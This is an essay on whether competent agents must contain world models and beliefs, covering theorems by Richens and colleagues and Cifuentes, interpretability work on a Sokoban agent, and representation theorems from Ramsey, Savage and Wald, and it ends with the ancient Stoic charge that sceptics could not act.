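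The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a δ of 0.25 achieves it with probability at least 0.6. The theorem is that if this holds for every goal of depth up to n, an observer can estimate each transition probability P from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

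For a transition probability of 0.5 and a goal depth n of 101, the error is at most about 0.07 if δ is 0, and 0.1 if δ is 0.5. Even if the agent is only a tenth as successful as the best policy (δ = 0.9), the estimate is accurate when the goals are deep enough. The bound is then about 0.22 at a depth of 101 and 0.022 at a depth of 10,001.

To get these estimates, the observer makes the agent choose between bets. Suppose a cheap repair restores the taxi driver's run-down car with a probability of 0.7, which the observer doesn't know. The car is now in good repair, and the observer sets the driver a goal that the driver can achieve in either of two ways:

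- start by ordering a repair, and then have at most k of the next ten repairs to a run-down car succeed;
- start by working, and then have more than k of them succeed.

The driver can't influence how many repairs succeed, so the only choice is which way to bet, and the first action reveals that choice. The observer repeats this for each k. When k is 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 0.65, so a driver who never errs starts by working. When k is 7, "at most 7" has a probability of 0.62, so the driver starts with a repair. Because the driver switches at 7, the observer divides 7 by 10 and estimates 0.7. A driver with a δ of 0.5 may take the worse bet when it is at least half as likely to win as the better one. This driver could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the observer's estimate could range from 0.6 to 0.8.

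The opening action uses one sub-goal and each attempt uses two, so ten attempts make a depth of 21 and fifty make a depth of 101. The formula overstates the error for a faultless agent, because the switch comes within one success of the average, so the error after fifty attempts is at most 0.02. Rare events are harder to detect. If a repair worked only 1% of the time, fifty attempts would most likely produce no successes, and the observer would estimate the probability as zero. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent with limited goals need not have learned about such events.

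The bets also show a limit of Brooks's strategy. The driver has to commit before any of the ten repairs has happened, and can't tell by looking at the car how many will work. A driver who could try a few repairs first might manage without knowing the probability in advance, but these goals don't allow a trial.

### What the experiment showed

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents at each of several random-walk lengths, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The mean errors were as follows.

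| Training steps | Goals of depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 4,000 | 0.088 | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Estimates were more accurate with better-trained agents and, up to a point, with deeper goals. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the method still worked.

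However, these agents were model-based. Each one learned a table of transition probabilities from its random walk and used it to plan. The experiment usefully shows that an agent's choices can reveal a model already known to be there, but it doesn't test the more interesting case of an agent trained without one.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that near-complete failures are unavoidable for any imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 1, there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which such an agent does worse. The theorem's assumption is therefore very demanding once n is large. They propose checking agents one transition at a time instead. In a maze with 625 states, they put a key and a door at transitions where their agent had passed the check, and it reliably fetched the key and opened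 the door. It often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions where it had failed. The check requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, so it suits auditing what an agent knows rather than learning from the agent.

Lu and colleagues also prove that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, someone can construct a false model on which the same behaviour looks competent. A driver who always bets that most repairs will succeed looks skilled to an observer who assumes that repairs nearly always work. An observer who doesn't know whether the agent is competent therefore can't tell whether the extracted model describes the world. Richens and colleagues point out that if the agent merely acts consistently with its own model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is true.

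### Agents outside the theorem

Suppose two buttons light a lamp with the same probability. An agent that wants the lamp lit at the next step can press either one, and its choice is optimal whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9. Richens and colleagues use cases like this to prove a second theorem, that a policy optimal for every goal that must come true at the next step need not let an observer narrow down any transition probability. The observer can infer that the chosen action is at least as likely to succeed as the others, but not how likely any of them is to succeed. The car buyer's long card revealed a credence from a single purchase only because each line changed the size of the possible loss. Here the agent either achieves a goal or doesn't, so the observer can't vary the stakes and needs repeated attempts instead.

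The first theorem also doesn't cover agents with one fixed goal, which include most learners that store values or weights. Such an agent can be good at its task even though its policy leaves most of the environment undetermined. For example, with the payoffs and discount factor used earlier, a taxi driver who wants only to maximise income should work when the car is in good repair and service it when it is run-down, as long as a service has more than about a 37% chance of restoring the car. An observer who knew everything else about the trade would learn from this policy only that the chance is above about 37%.

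The theorem doesn't cover changing environments, because the observer can estimate the transition probabilities only if they stay fixed. Conant and Ashby had allowed for slow change, with a regulator that changes along with the system. In the setting for Exp3, an adversary can set the rewards in any way, so there may be no stable pattern for a model to describe.

Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough different changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Richens and colleagues combine the two results and find that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. Suppose a car's warning light comes on when the engine overheats. While the car stays the same, a driver only needs to know how often the two go together. If someone disconnects the light, the driver needs to know that the heat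 causes the light and not the other way round.

### Randomized agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that an agent that is good enough reveals a model even if it chooses at random. The observer has to know how likely the agent is to take each opening action, and looks for the value of k at which the agent starts to favour the other bet. The estimates are less accurate than for an agent that doesn't randomise. For a transition probability of 0.5 and fifty attempts, the two bounds compare as follows.

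| Failure rate δ | Deterministic agent | Randomized agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | no guarantee |

The guarantee disappears at 0.5 because an agent can then toss a coin for every bet. It wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy, and we can infer nothing from its choices.

Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when the agent can't fully see what state it is in. Surprisingly, it holds even for an agent that always observes the same thing and never knows where it is. This is possible because the goals refer to the actual states, so the agent can achieve one without realising it, and because they have no time limit. The agent only has to get its opening bet right, since it can then wander at random and will eventually make all the attempts it needs. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals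 referred to what the agent observes, such an agent could be optimal while knowing nothing about the underlying states, and that a penalty for slowness might make the result false. The extension is therefore correct but arguably has little bearing on realistic agents with limited senses, which usually have to notice when they have succeeded and have limited time.

Cifuentes's other improvement does make the theorem easier to apply, because he shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for deterministic agents. The original goals combine a huge number of alternatives, one for each order in which the successes and failures could come. With two alternatives, the agent might choose between betting on one success and betting on several failures in a row. If it always picks the likelier bet, and it prefers three failures to one success but one success to four failures, the probability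 of success must be between about 0.28 and 0.32. The error also shrinks faster as the goals get deeper, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n rather than 1/√n.

### Whether the agent has the model and uses it

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to a general agent. This seems right as a claim about learning, for the agents and environments they consider. Any process that produces a general agent's policy has to acquire as much information about the environment as an accurate model contains, so training a policy directly doesn't avoid the difficulty of modelling it. That removes one of the main attractions of Brooks's approach. But they say they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with one, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

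Part of the dispute is over what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that the term is still ambiguous, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a world model. There is also a factual question about what happens inside the agent, and the answer differs between agents.

The taxi driver's stored values are a simple case. In the original example, someone who knew the correct value of servicing a run-down car and everything else about the trade could infer that a service always works. So the table contains this information, but the driver has no way to extract it.

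An agent could pass the observer's whole test by looking up answers. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With fifty attempts, the observer needs about fifty either-or goals for each transition, so a table with 100,000 lines could list the agent's first choice for every goal in the test, and another 400 lines could list how to get from any state to any other. The observer would then extract an accurate model from an agent that only read the table. No such table could cover every goal of that depth, because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that could handle them all would have to work out its answers from something much smaller. A model is the obvious candidate, though the theorem doesn't show that it is the only one.

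Even an agent that works out its answers might not have a separate part of its memory that holds its model of the world. A traveller planning a route through unfamiliar country could start with a rough route, draw a batch of random maps, and check how well each one fits the landmarks seen so far. The traveller then shifts the route slightly to suit each map, giving more weight to the maps that fit better, throws the maps away and draws some more. Under suitable conditions, this produces the same route as first working out how likely each map is and then planning with the result, but the traveller never has a best map or a record of which maps are likely. If an agent models and plans by gradual improvement, someone can in principle build another agent that reaches the same plan with its modelling and planning entangled in this way, though it generally needs more computation.

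This is a good objection to the idea that success requires a separate model, but it doesn't support the view that success requires no model. The traveller keeps no map but consults thousands, each a prediction of where a route leads. A procedure that consults predictions isn't model-free, even if it doesn't store them. The objection also leaves open whether the most efficient way to plan equally well would keep the two jobs separate. Wentworth's result about the guide's notes suggests that limited memory favours separating them, at least when information arrives long before the agent knows what it will be for.

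The probabilities that an observer extracts meet the first of Thobani's two requirements, because they are predictions about the environment. A list of the agent's choices isn't enough to establish the second, that the agent can use these predictions to guide its behaviour, because that depends on how the agent works inside.

### Looking inside an agent trained without a model

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal workings of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to think ahead. The agent was a neural network that learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, without being given a model of the game.

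Bush and colleagues first trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. These classifiers did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, which suggests that the network had already computed much of the answer. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the examples the researchers examined, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent seemed to drop a route when it turned out to be blocked. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate.

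They then changed the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and altered the network's activity so that it represented the short path as one the agent would never take and the long path as the one it would take. The agent took the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered, compared with 28% to 34% after random changes of similar size. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the agent push a box the long way round. This worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

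Richens and colleagues worry that this kind of evidence can be circular, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly when someone alters its representations already assumes that it has a causal model. The worry seems weaker here, since Bush and colleagues measured how often the agent followed the altered plan instead of assuming that it would, and used the random changes as a comparison.

So this agent appears to make predictions and act on them, as Thobani requires. But its predictions cover less than the model in the theorem does. The classifiers read off where the agent will go and what will happen to the boxes as a result, whereas a full model would also cover actions the agent does not plan to take. Bush and colleagues also define planning more loosely than is usual in their field. On their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting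 their consequences and is guided by them, whether or not it has an explicit model. Their evidence that the agent evaluates sequences in this way comes mainly from examples.

They found signs of planning in a differently designed Sokoban network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents trained this way learn to plan in general. The theorem about many goals doesn't explain why this agent learned to plan, because the agent's goal was always to get the boxes onto the targets. But each new level rearranges the walls, boxes and targets, which may have had much the same effect as giving the agent a new goal.

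## Whether consistent choices show that an agent has beliefs

The probabilities that Richens and colleagues extract from an agent's choices describe its environment. An older argument is about the agent itself. It holds that anyone who chooses consistently thereby has credences, even if they have never thought about probability.

1. A rational agent's choices satisfy certain axioms. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
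2. If an agent's choices satisfy the axioms, there are credences and utilities such that the agent always chooses as if to maximise expected utility with them.
3. An agent whose choices fit those credences has those credences.

The middle step is a mathematical theorem, and several people have proved versions of it. A credence that fits an agent's choices is an as-if belief. The last step amounts to the claim that an agent's as-if beliefs are its beliefs. If the argument works, nobody can choose rationally without beliefs.

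### Ramsey's bets

Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", published in 1931, describes how to measure a person's credences from their choices. The odds a person would accept on a bet depend on how much they care about money as well as on their credences, so Ramsey's method first measures how much they value the prizes.

Suppose a friend would like a watch. We find an event that matters to her only because of the prizes that depend on it, such as a coin toss. If she doesn't care whether she wins the watch on heads or on tails, her credence in heads is 1/2. Let the watch be worth 100 to her and getting nothing be worth 0. If she is indifferent between a lamp for certain and a toss that gives her the watch on heads and nothing on tails, the lamp is worth 50. If she is indifferent between a radio for certain and a toss that gives her the watch on heads and the lamp on tails, the radio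 is worth 75. Now we offer her either the radio for certain or the watch only if it rains tomorrow. If she is again indifferent, her credence in rain, p, satisfies 100p = 75, so it is 0.75.

The method requires consistency because there is more than one way to measure each value. If a pen is worth 25 to her, she should also be indifferent between the lamp for certain and a toss that gives her either the radio or the pen. If she isn't, the numbers don't describe her preferences. Ramsey's axioms exclude such conflicts.

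*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* distinguishes the problem of measuring beliefs and desires from that of justifying a theory of what rational ones are like, and notes that decision theorists have rarely separated the two. We got the figure of 0.75 by assuming that the friend has a credence in rain and weights the value of the watch by it, so the figure can't be evidence for that assumption.

### Savage's axioms

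Savage's 1954 theorem starts only from an agent's preferences among acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. His main axioms, in words, are these:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and the comparisons never run in a circle.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to which act the agent prefers. This is the sure-thing principle.
- If the agent prefers one outcome to another, it does so whichever state is the actual one.
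- If the agent would rather win a prize on one event than on another, it would still rather do so when the prize changes.
- The agent can divide the states so finely that changing what happens in any one small part never reverses a strict preference.

Savage also assumes that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. From his assumptions, he proves that exactly one set of probabilities, together with one utility scale, reproduces all the agent's preferences. The utility scale is unique except for its zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

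The probabilities come from the friend's preferences between bets. Suppose she would rather win the watch if it rains than if a coin lands heads. Her as-if credence in rain is then above 1/2. To find it more precisely, we can offer her bets on ten tosses of the coin, which have 1,024 possible sequences, after checking that she has no preference about which sequence to bet on. If she would rather bet on rain than on a list of 716 sequences, but would rather bet on a list of 717 than on rain, her as-if credence in rain is between 716/1,024 and 717/1,024, or about 0.70. More tosses would narrow the range, and the axiom about fine divisions ensures that we can make it as narrow as we like.

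### Wald's undominated rules

The statistician Abraham Wald started from what a rule achieves in each state. Take the car buyer again, with the honest inspector who is right 90% of the time. The buyer could follow any of four rules, which have these average results:

| Rule | Good car | Lemon |
|---|---|---|
| Always buy | +4,000 | −6,000 |
| Buy only after a pass | +3,600 | −600 |
| Buy only after a fail | +400 | −5,400 |
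| Never buy | 0 | 0 |

One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Buying only after a pass dominates buying only after a fail, which is not the best rule for any prior, meaning a credence the buyer might have before the inspection. Nothing dominates the other three rules, and each has the highest expected value for some prior. As found earlier, never buying is best for priors below 1/7, always buying is best above about 0.93, and buying only after a pass is best in between.

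Wald (1947) proved in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under weak conditions, if a rule isn't optimal for any prior, then some rule that is optimal for a prior does at least as well in every state. Chaganty (1986) states in *On The Elementary Theorems of Decision Theory* that when the number of states is finite, every undominated rule is optimal for some prior.

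This requires counting randomised rules as options. In *Complete Class* (2018), Demski gives an example with two possible worlds and four actions, one of which is dominated by all the others. Of the remaining three, one is worth 2 in both worlds, another 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and the last 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither of the risky actions dominates the safe one, yet no prior makes the safe one best. But an agent who tosses a coin to choose between the risky actions gets 5.5 on average in either world, so the coin toss dominates the safe action.

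The proof is geometric. If we plot each rule's results with one axis for each state, randomising between rules fills in the gaps between the points, so the achievable results form a region with no dents. The results that would improve on an undominated rule lie outside that region. A straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two states) can therefore separate those results from the achievable ones, and its slope gives the prior.

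Demski notes that it is strange for an argument for using probabilities to assume probabilities for what the agent observes. He suggests making the inspector's error part of the state, so that "lemon that passes" and "lemon that fails" are separate columns, and he sketches a similar treatment of the coin.

When there are infinitely many states, an undominated rule may not be optimal for any prior. Suppose a surveyor takes one measurement of a quantity that could be any real number and reports it unchanged. If the measurement error is normally distributed with variance 1 and the penalty is the square of the report's error, no rule dominates this one. But a surveyor with a normal prior centred on 0 should adjust the measurement towards 0. With a prior variance of 9, the best report is 0.9 times the measurement, and with a variance of 99, it is 0.99 times. Reporting the measurement unchanged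 is the limit of these rules as the prior gets wider. That limit corresponds to a prior spread evenly over all real numbers, and no probability distribution is spread that way.

Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, explain that, under regularity conditions, every undominated rule is a limit of optimal rules in this way. But a limit of optimal rules can still be dominated. Charles Stein showed that this happens when the surveyor measures three or more unrelated quantities and reports every measurement unchanged. Even a rule that is exactly optimal for a prior may be dominated, as *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) notes. For example, a buyer who is certain that a car is good expects to lose nothing by refusing a free guarantee against lemons.

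Duanmu and Roy restore a closer match by allowing priors with infinitely small probabilities. This works mathematically, but it makes the last step of the argument harder to accept. The claim that the surveyor holds infinitesimal credences because they reported a measurement is less plausible than the claim that the friend is 70% confident of rain.

### Whether rational choice satisfies the axioms

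Daniel Ellsberg's best-known example, from 1961, uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely. No credences fit both choices. The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets also win if the ball is yellow, and by the sure-thing principle that should not change which bet people prefer.

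These choices are hard to dismiss as careless mistakes. Someone who bets on red knows that 30 of the 90 balls win, whereas there may be no black balls. Someone who bets on "black or yellow" knows that 60 win, whereas possibly only 30 are red or yellow. Choosing the option with the highest guaranteed expected gain therefore leads to exactly the choices Ellsberg described, and people can follow this rule deliberately and defend it. Anyone who holds that rationality requires the sure-thing principle has to explain what is wrong with this rule.

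Other violations look more like mistakes. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, give the example of people who will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. They also cite experiments in which people reliably violate Savage's axioms, including the one against circular preferences. These mistakes don't refute a claim about rational choice. But the shoppers plainly have beliefs about prices and distances, so an agent can have beliefs without choosing consistently. Satisfying the axioms therefore can't be what makes it true that the shoppers have beliefs.

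### Different credences that fit the same choices

Suppose someone is indifferent between getting a euro if it rains and getting a euro if it stays dry. Their indifference fits a credence in rain of 1/2 if a euro is worth the same to them either way. But if they sell ice cream and need money more when it rains, a euro might be worth twice as much to them then. Their indifference would then fit a credence of 1/3, because 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1.

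No further choices of this kind would settle which is right. If $p_i$ is the agent's credence in state i and $u_i(x)$ is the utility of outcome x in that state, the value of an act is a sum of terms that we can rewrite using any positive number $k_i$:

$$p_i\,u_i(x) = \frac{p_i}{k_i}\cdot k_i\,u_i(x)$$

After we rescale the new credences to add up to 1, they give the same ranking of acts. Watching the seller respond to evidence doesn't distinguish the two descriptions either. Suppose a forecast of rain is four times as likely when rain is coming as when it isn't. The forecast raises a credence of 1/2 to 4/5 and a credence of 1/3 to 2/3. If each further euro is worth as much as the last, then on either description the seller would, after the forecast, give up a bet of up to four euros on dry weather for a bet of one euro on rain.

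Savage's result that only one set of probabilities fits an agent's choices assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state. His axioms don't guarantee this, though they do require the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state. The seller meets that requirement, since more money is better in any weather. If the seller's real credence is 1/3, their choices can satisfy every axiom and the theorem will still assign them a credence of 1/2. Meacham and Weisberg note that standard theorems can't correctly represent agents whose utilities depend on the state, and that we are arguably such agents.

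The same problem affects Wald's theorem. If a loss on a lemon hurts the car buyer twice as much, because a buyer with a lemon needs the money more, the same three rules remain undominated. But the priors for which it is best to buy only after a pass now run from 1/4 to about 0.96, instead of from 1/7 to 0.93. Demski's article gives another example. If we replace the possible worlds with people, the same proof shows that a group decision that can't be improved for everyone maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, where the weights measure how much each person counts. The proof gives us a set of weights, but we need a further argument to show that they are anyone's credences.

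The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out another way the representation isn't unique. We can change the numbers for credences and change the decision rule to compensate. For instance, Meacham and Weisberg replace each credence p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. A credence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.75 becomes 2 and 0.9 becomes 8. These numbers violate all the axioms of probability, but an agent that converts them back before averaging utilities makes the same choices.

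One response is that this is only a change of notation, like giving a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that it is unclear what even the usual representation means without an account of when two representations mean the same thing. Zynda thinks the only real features of someone's beliefs are those that all the representations share. On this view, it is a fact that the friend thinks rain is more likely than dry weather, but not that she thinks it is three times as likely.

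Meacham and Weisberg object that this discards too much. It leaves no fact about whether one person is more confident than another, or whether someone thinks one thing much more likely than another. Such facts help to explain behaviour, such as why people hesitate over some bets and not others. I would add that for the ice-cream seller even the order of likelihood is in doubt. On one description rain and dry weather are equally likely, and on the other dry weather is twice as likely. Once utilities can vary with the state, the representations don't share even the comparisons that Zynda wanted to keep.

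### Whether fitting a credence amounts to having it

Meacham and Weisberg argue that even if only one credence fit an agent's preferences, the agent might not have it. A cash machine behaves like a tireless human bank teller without being one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, after a blow to the head, acquires the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty while his preferences among actions stay the same. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and knows how to do it, yet he still chooses what keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the credences he had before the blow, because it derives them from his preferences alone.

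They then ask what kind of claim we make when we say that an agent has the credences that fit its choices. If the claim is about how minds work, it needs evidence. Psychologists have found that other theories predict people's choices better than expected utility theory does, and nobody has studied an agent who satisfies every axiom. Such an agent might have beliefs that don't come in numbers, or might combine its credences and utilities by an unfamiliar rule. If the claim instead defines "credence", it is true but has no bearing on what we ordinarily mean by confidence.

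Consistency over a very wide range of choices gives some reason to think that something compact inside the agent generates them, just as an agent with a huge number of goals is unlikely to be reading its answers from a table. A supporter of the argument might reply that credences are the best explanation of this consistency, but the choices could be generated by something compact other than a set of credences combined with a set of utilities.

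Interpretationists, among them Daniel Dennett, have a more radical reply. On their view, to have a belief just is to behave in a way that makes sense if one has it, so beliefs aren't hidden states that behaviour may or may not match. The friend's choices are then part of what her credence in rain consists in, rather than a clue to it. An interpretationist can say that the injured Holmes doesn't have Moriarty's credences, since nothing he does reflects them. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this and answer that anyone who calls the case impossible is adding an assumption about belief that isn't part of the theorem.

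That answer is correct, but an interpretationist can accept it and defend the assumption separately. The harder problem is deciding which behaviour counts. If only choices among acts count, there is no fact about whether the ice-cream seller's credence is 1/2 or 1/3. If we also count what the seller says, infers and is surprised by, as broader dispositional accounts of belief do, we may be able to tell. A seller who says that it will probably stay dry, but that a wet day would leave them short of money, is best understood as having a credence of 1/3. This broader version of the view seems more plausible to me, and it gives up the claim that consistent choices are enough to show that an agent has beliefs.

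The narrow form also makes decision theory's advice empty. Meacham and Weisberg point out that if having credences and utilities means choosing as if to maximise expected utility with them, every agent who has them already follows the advice. They describe a man, Jones, who pours a glass of good whisky down the sink even though drinking it has the highest expected utility for him. If rationality requires only that Jones's choices fit some credences and utilities, he has done nothing irrational, because pouring the whisky away fits the credences and utilities of a puritan.

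David Christensen tried to avoid the problem by accepting that a person's choices may not match their credences and proposing a norm to connect the two. Under this norm, someone more confident of one event than of another ought to prefer a prize that depends on the first. He hoped to derive from this that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. But the converted numbers 0, 2 and 8 put events in the same order as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, so someone whose credences really were 0, 2 and 8 could follow the norm perfectly. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) wants to reverse the order of the argument, first justifying probabilistic credences by how close they come to the truth and then working out what a person who has them should prefer.

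### Consistent choices and the procedure behind them

According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum coauthored by the AI safety researcher Jesse Clifton, these theorems show that an agent whose choices don't fit any prior and utility function is liable to choose a dominated course of action. They don't show that the agent has to write down probabilities and calculate with them, or that it should behave as if it had any particular prior.

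A car buyer who obeys the card, for example, follows an undominated rule, and so does one who always buys used cars out of optimism. Wald's theorem rules out only the perverse buyer who chooses the cars that fail. The obedient buyer's choices fit any prior from 1/7 to 0.93, and it would be odd to insist that the buyer must have held one of them.

Clifton's post describes a procedure that makes an agent immune to sure losses without using precise credences. The agent states a range of probabilities and uses a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality to find which plans are permissible given that range. It then picks one of them, perhaps on moral grounds or by looking at the worst case.

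The earlier buyer has no inspector and can put the chance of a good car only between 0.5 and 0.8. Buying and walking away are both permissible. The buyer walks away because they promised their spouse not to take risks with their savings. An observer who knows only the payoffs will conclude that the buyer's credence is at most 0.6. The buyer would reject that description because, in their view, the evidence doesn't favour the lower part of the range over the upper part, and the promise decided the matter. An observer who knew about the promise could include it in the utilities, but the choice would then be consistent with every credence in the range, and the observer would still have no reason to attribute a single credence to the buyer.

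The buyer already avoids dominated plans, so anyone who argues that the buyer ought to have a precise credence needs a different reason. Clifton's post suggests that this reason would have to come from principles such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses, or the principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Those are principles about what to believe, and someone who doubts that action requires beliefs has not yet been given a reason to adopt them.

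## The ancient argument that a person without beliefs could not act

The Stoics, philosophers who began teaching in Athens around 300 BCE, argued that a person without beliefs could not act. They used this argument against the sceptics, who aimed to live without beliefs. The charge is called *apraxia*, Greek for inaction. It is much older than the argument from consistent choices and does not depend on it.

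The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* explains that *skepsis* means investigation, and that the sceptics aimed to affirm nothing until they had found the truth. There were two groups, the Academics and the Pyrrhonists. Arcesilaus took over Plato's Academy in about 268 BCE and, as Thorsrud describes in *Arcesilaus and Carneades*, began its sceptical phase. Carneades led the school about a century later. The Pyrrhonists took their name from Pyrrho, who left no writings. Most of what we know about them comes from Sextus Empiricus, a doctor of the second century CE.

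The sceptics gave up their beliefs through argument. When two opinions conflicted, they looked for a test that would pick out the true one, found none they could trust, and ended up with equally strong cases for both. Arcesilaus could also argue from the Stoics' own view that a wise person avoids mere opinion and assents only to impressions that could not be false. He argued that no impression meets this standard, in which case a wise person will assent to nothing.

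### From impression to action

The charge relies on a Stoic theory of action, which *Scepticism and action* (Vogt 2010) summarises. An impression is the way something strikes a person, and a practical impression presents an act as one to be done. The person can assent to an impression, which means accepting it as true, or withhold assent. Assent to a practical impression is also an impulse, which sets off the action unless something external prevents it.

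Suppose a woman in a room wants to go to the market. It strikes her that there is a door in front of her and that she should go out through it. She assents, and in assenting she already has the impulse to walk. If the door is unlocked, she leaves. Given this theory, the argument is short:

1. Anyone who acts has assented to an impression that something is to be done.
2. Assenting to an impression means taking it to be true, which is believing it.
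3. A sceptic believes nothing.
4. Therefore a sceptic does not act.

Sceptics obviously did act, so their opponents concluded that they had beliefs after all.

How serious the charge is depends on what counts as acting. The crudest version is that a sceptic could not move. Sextus's critics complained that the sceptic "stays fixed like some vegetable" (quoted in Grgić, *Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs*, 2016). Another version is that the sceptic would move but come to harm. One early biographer described Pyrrho walking towards carts, cliffs and dogs while his friends followed to keep him safe. The physician Galen asked whether a Pyrrhonist would stay sitting on a ship after everyone else had gone ashore, unsure whether the land was really land.

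A subtler version of the argument is that a sceptic might still move around as a dog does, but could not act for a reason. In the Stoic theory, animals have impressions and impulses but don't assent as adult humans do. De Sá Pereira (2022), in *Neo-Pyrrhonism*, suspects that the two sides were partly talking past each other, because Arcesilaus counted any bodily movement as action, while the Stoics counted only what someone does for a reason.

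Critics can also charge that a sceptic could not live well. Sextus's critics imagined a tyrant who orders a sceptic to do something unspeakable, under threat of torture. The sceptic will either obey or choose to die, and either choice seems to reveal a conviction that the alternative is worse. Someone with no such conviction would have no basis for the most important decisions of their life.

### Arcesilaus

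Arcesilaus denied the first premise. He argued that a suitable impression can trigger an impulse without assent. Frede (1987), in *The Skeptic's Beliefs*, gives the example of a hungry person who gets their favourite food. They already have the hunger and the impression of the food, and it is hard to see why they would also need to judge that it really is their favourite food before eating it.

Colotes, a follower of Epicurus, wrote a book arguing that other philosophers' doctrines make life impossible. He asked why someone who suspends judgment doesn't walk into the wall when they want to go to the market. Plutarch, who records the question, answers on Arcesilaus's behalf that the door looks like a door to them and the wall doesn't. The person wants to go out, one part of the room looks like the way out, and they walk there.

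This is a good answer to the charge that a sceptic could not move. It is less successful as an account of rational agency, since a dog that wants to go out also heads for the door. To explain rational action, Arcesilaus appealed to "the reasonable" (*to eulogon*), which Thorsrud's *Arcesilaus* describes as his practical criterion. According to Sextus, Arcesilaus argued that happiness comes from prudence, that prudence lies in right actions, and that a right action is one that has a reasonable defence once done. He concluded that a person who follows the reasonable will act rightly and be happy. The Stoics could hardly object to the wording, because they defined an appropriate act as one with a reasonable defence.

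If a friend asks the woman why she went that way, she can reply that it looked like the way out and that other people were using it. She can give this defence even if she assented to nothing when she stood up. But if she chose the door *because* she would be able to defend the choice, she seems to have judged the defence a good one, and that judgment looks like a belief. The appeal to the reasonable therefore describes what she does better than it explains how she decides.

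Frede doubts that Arcesilaus, or any other sceptic, could have asserted the theory. The claim that action does not require belief is as much a theory as the claim that it does, and a sceptic is supposed to suspend judgment about both. Frede thinks the sceptics put it forward only to balance the Stoics' arguments. If so, Arcesilaus was consistent, but he did not claim to have shown that anyone can act without beliefs. The argument about the hungry person can still be sound regardless of who asserts it.

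### Carneades

Carneades offered a more discriminating guide, the persuasive impression. In *Pode o cético viver seu ceticismo?*, the Portuguese translation of a 1980 essay, Burnyeat (2009) points out that the Greek word *pithanon* means "convincing", though translators often render it as "probable". A persuasive impression is one that seems true but may be false. Carneades attached no numbers to it, so it is not a credence.

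He recognised three grades, which Sextus illustrates with stories. An impression in the lowest grade simply seems true. One in the middle grade also conflicts with no other impression. In one version of the myth, Menelaus brought a phantom of Helen back from Troy on his ship, and then met the real Helen on shore. He saw her clearly but did not trust the impression, because it also seemed to him that he had left Helen on board. An impression reaches the highest grade only after the person has also tested the surrounding impressions one by one. A man in a dark room sees a coil on the floor and jumps over it, taking it for a snake. He looks back and sees that it hasn't moved, but snakes lie still in cold weather, so he prods it with a stick before he concludes that it is a rope.

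How much testing to do depends on the stakes and the time available. On an ordinary day, the woman goes by the look of the door. Backstage at a theatre, where some doors are painted on, she might notice that this one casts no shadow and try the handle. If the theatre is on fire, she may have to run for the first thing that looks like a door.

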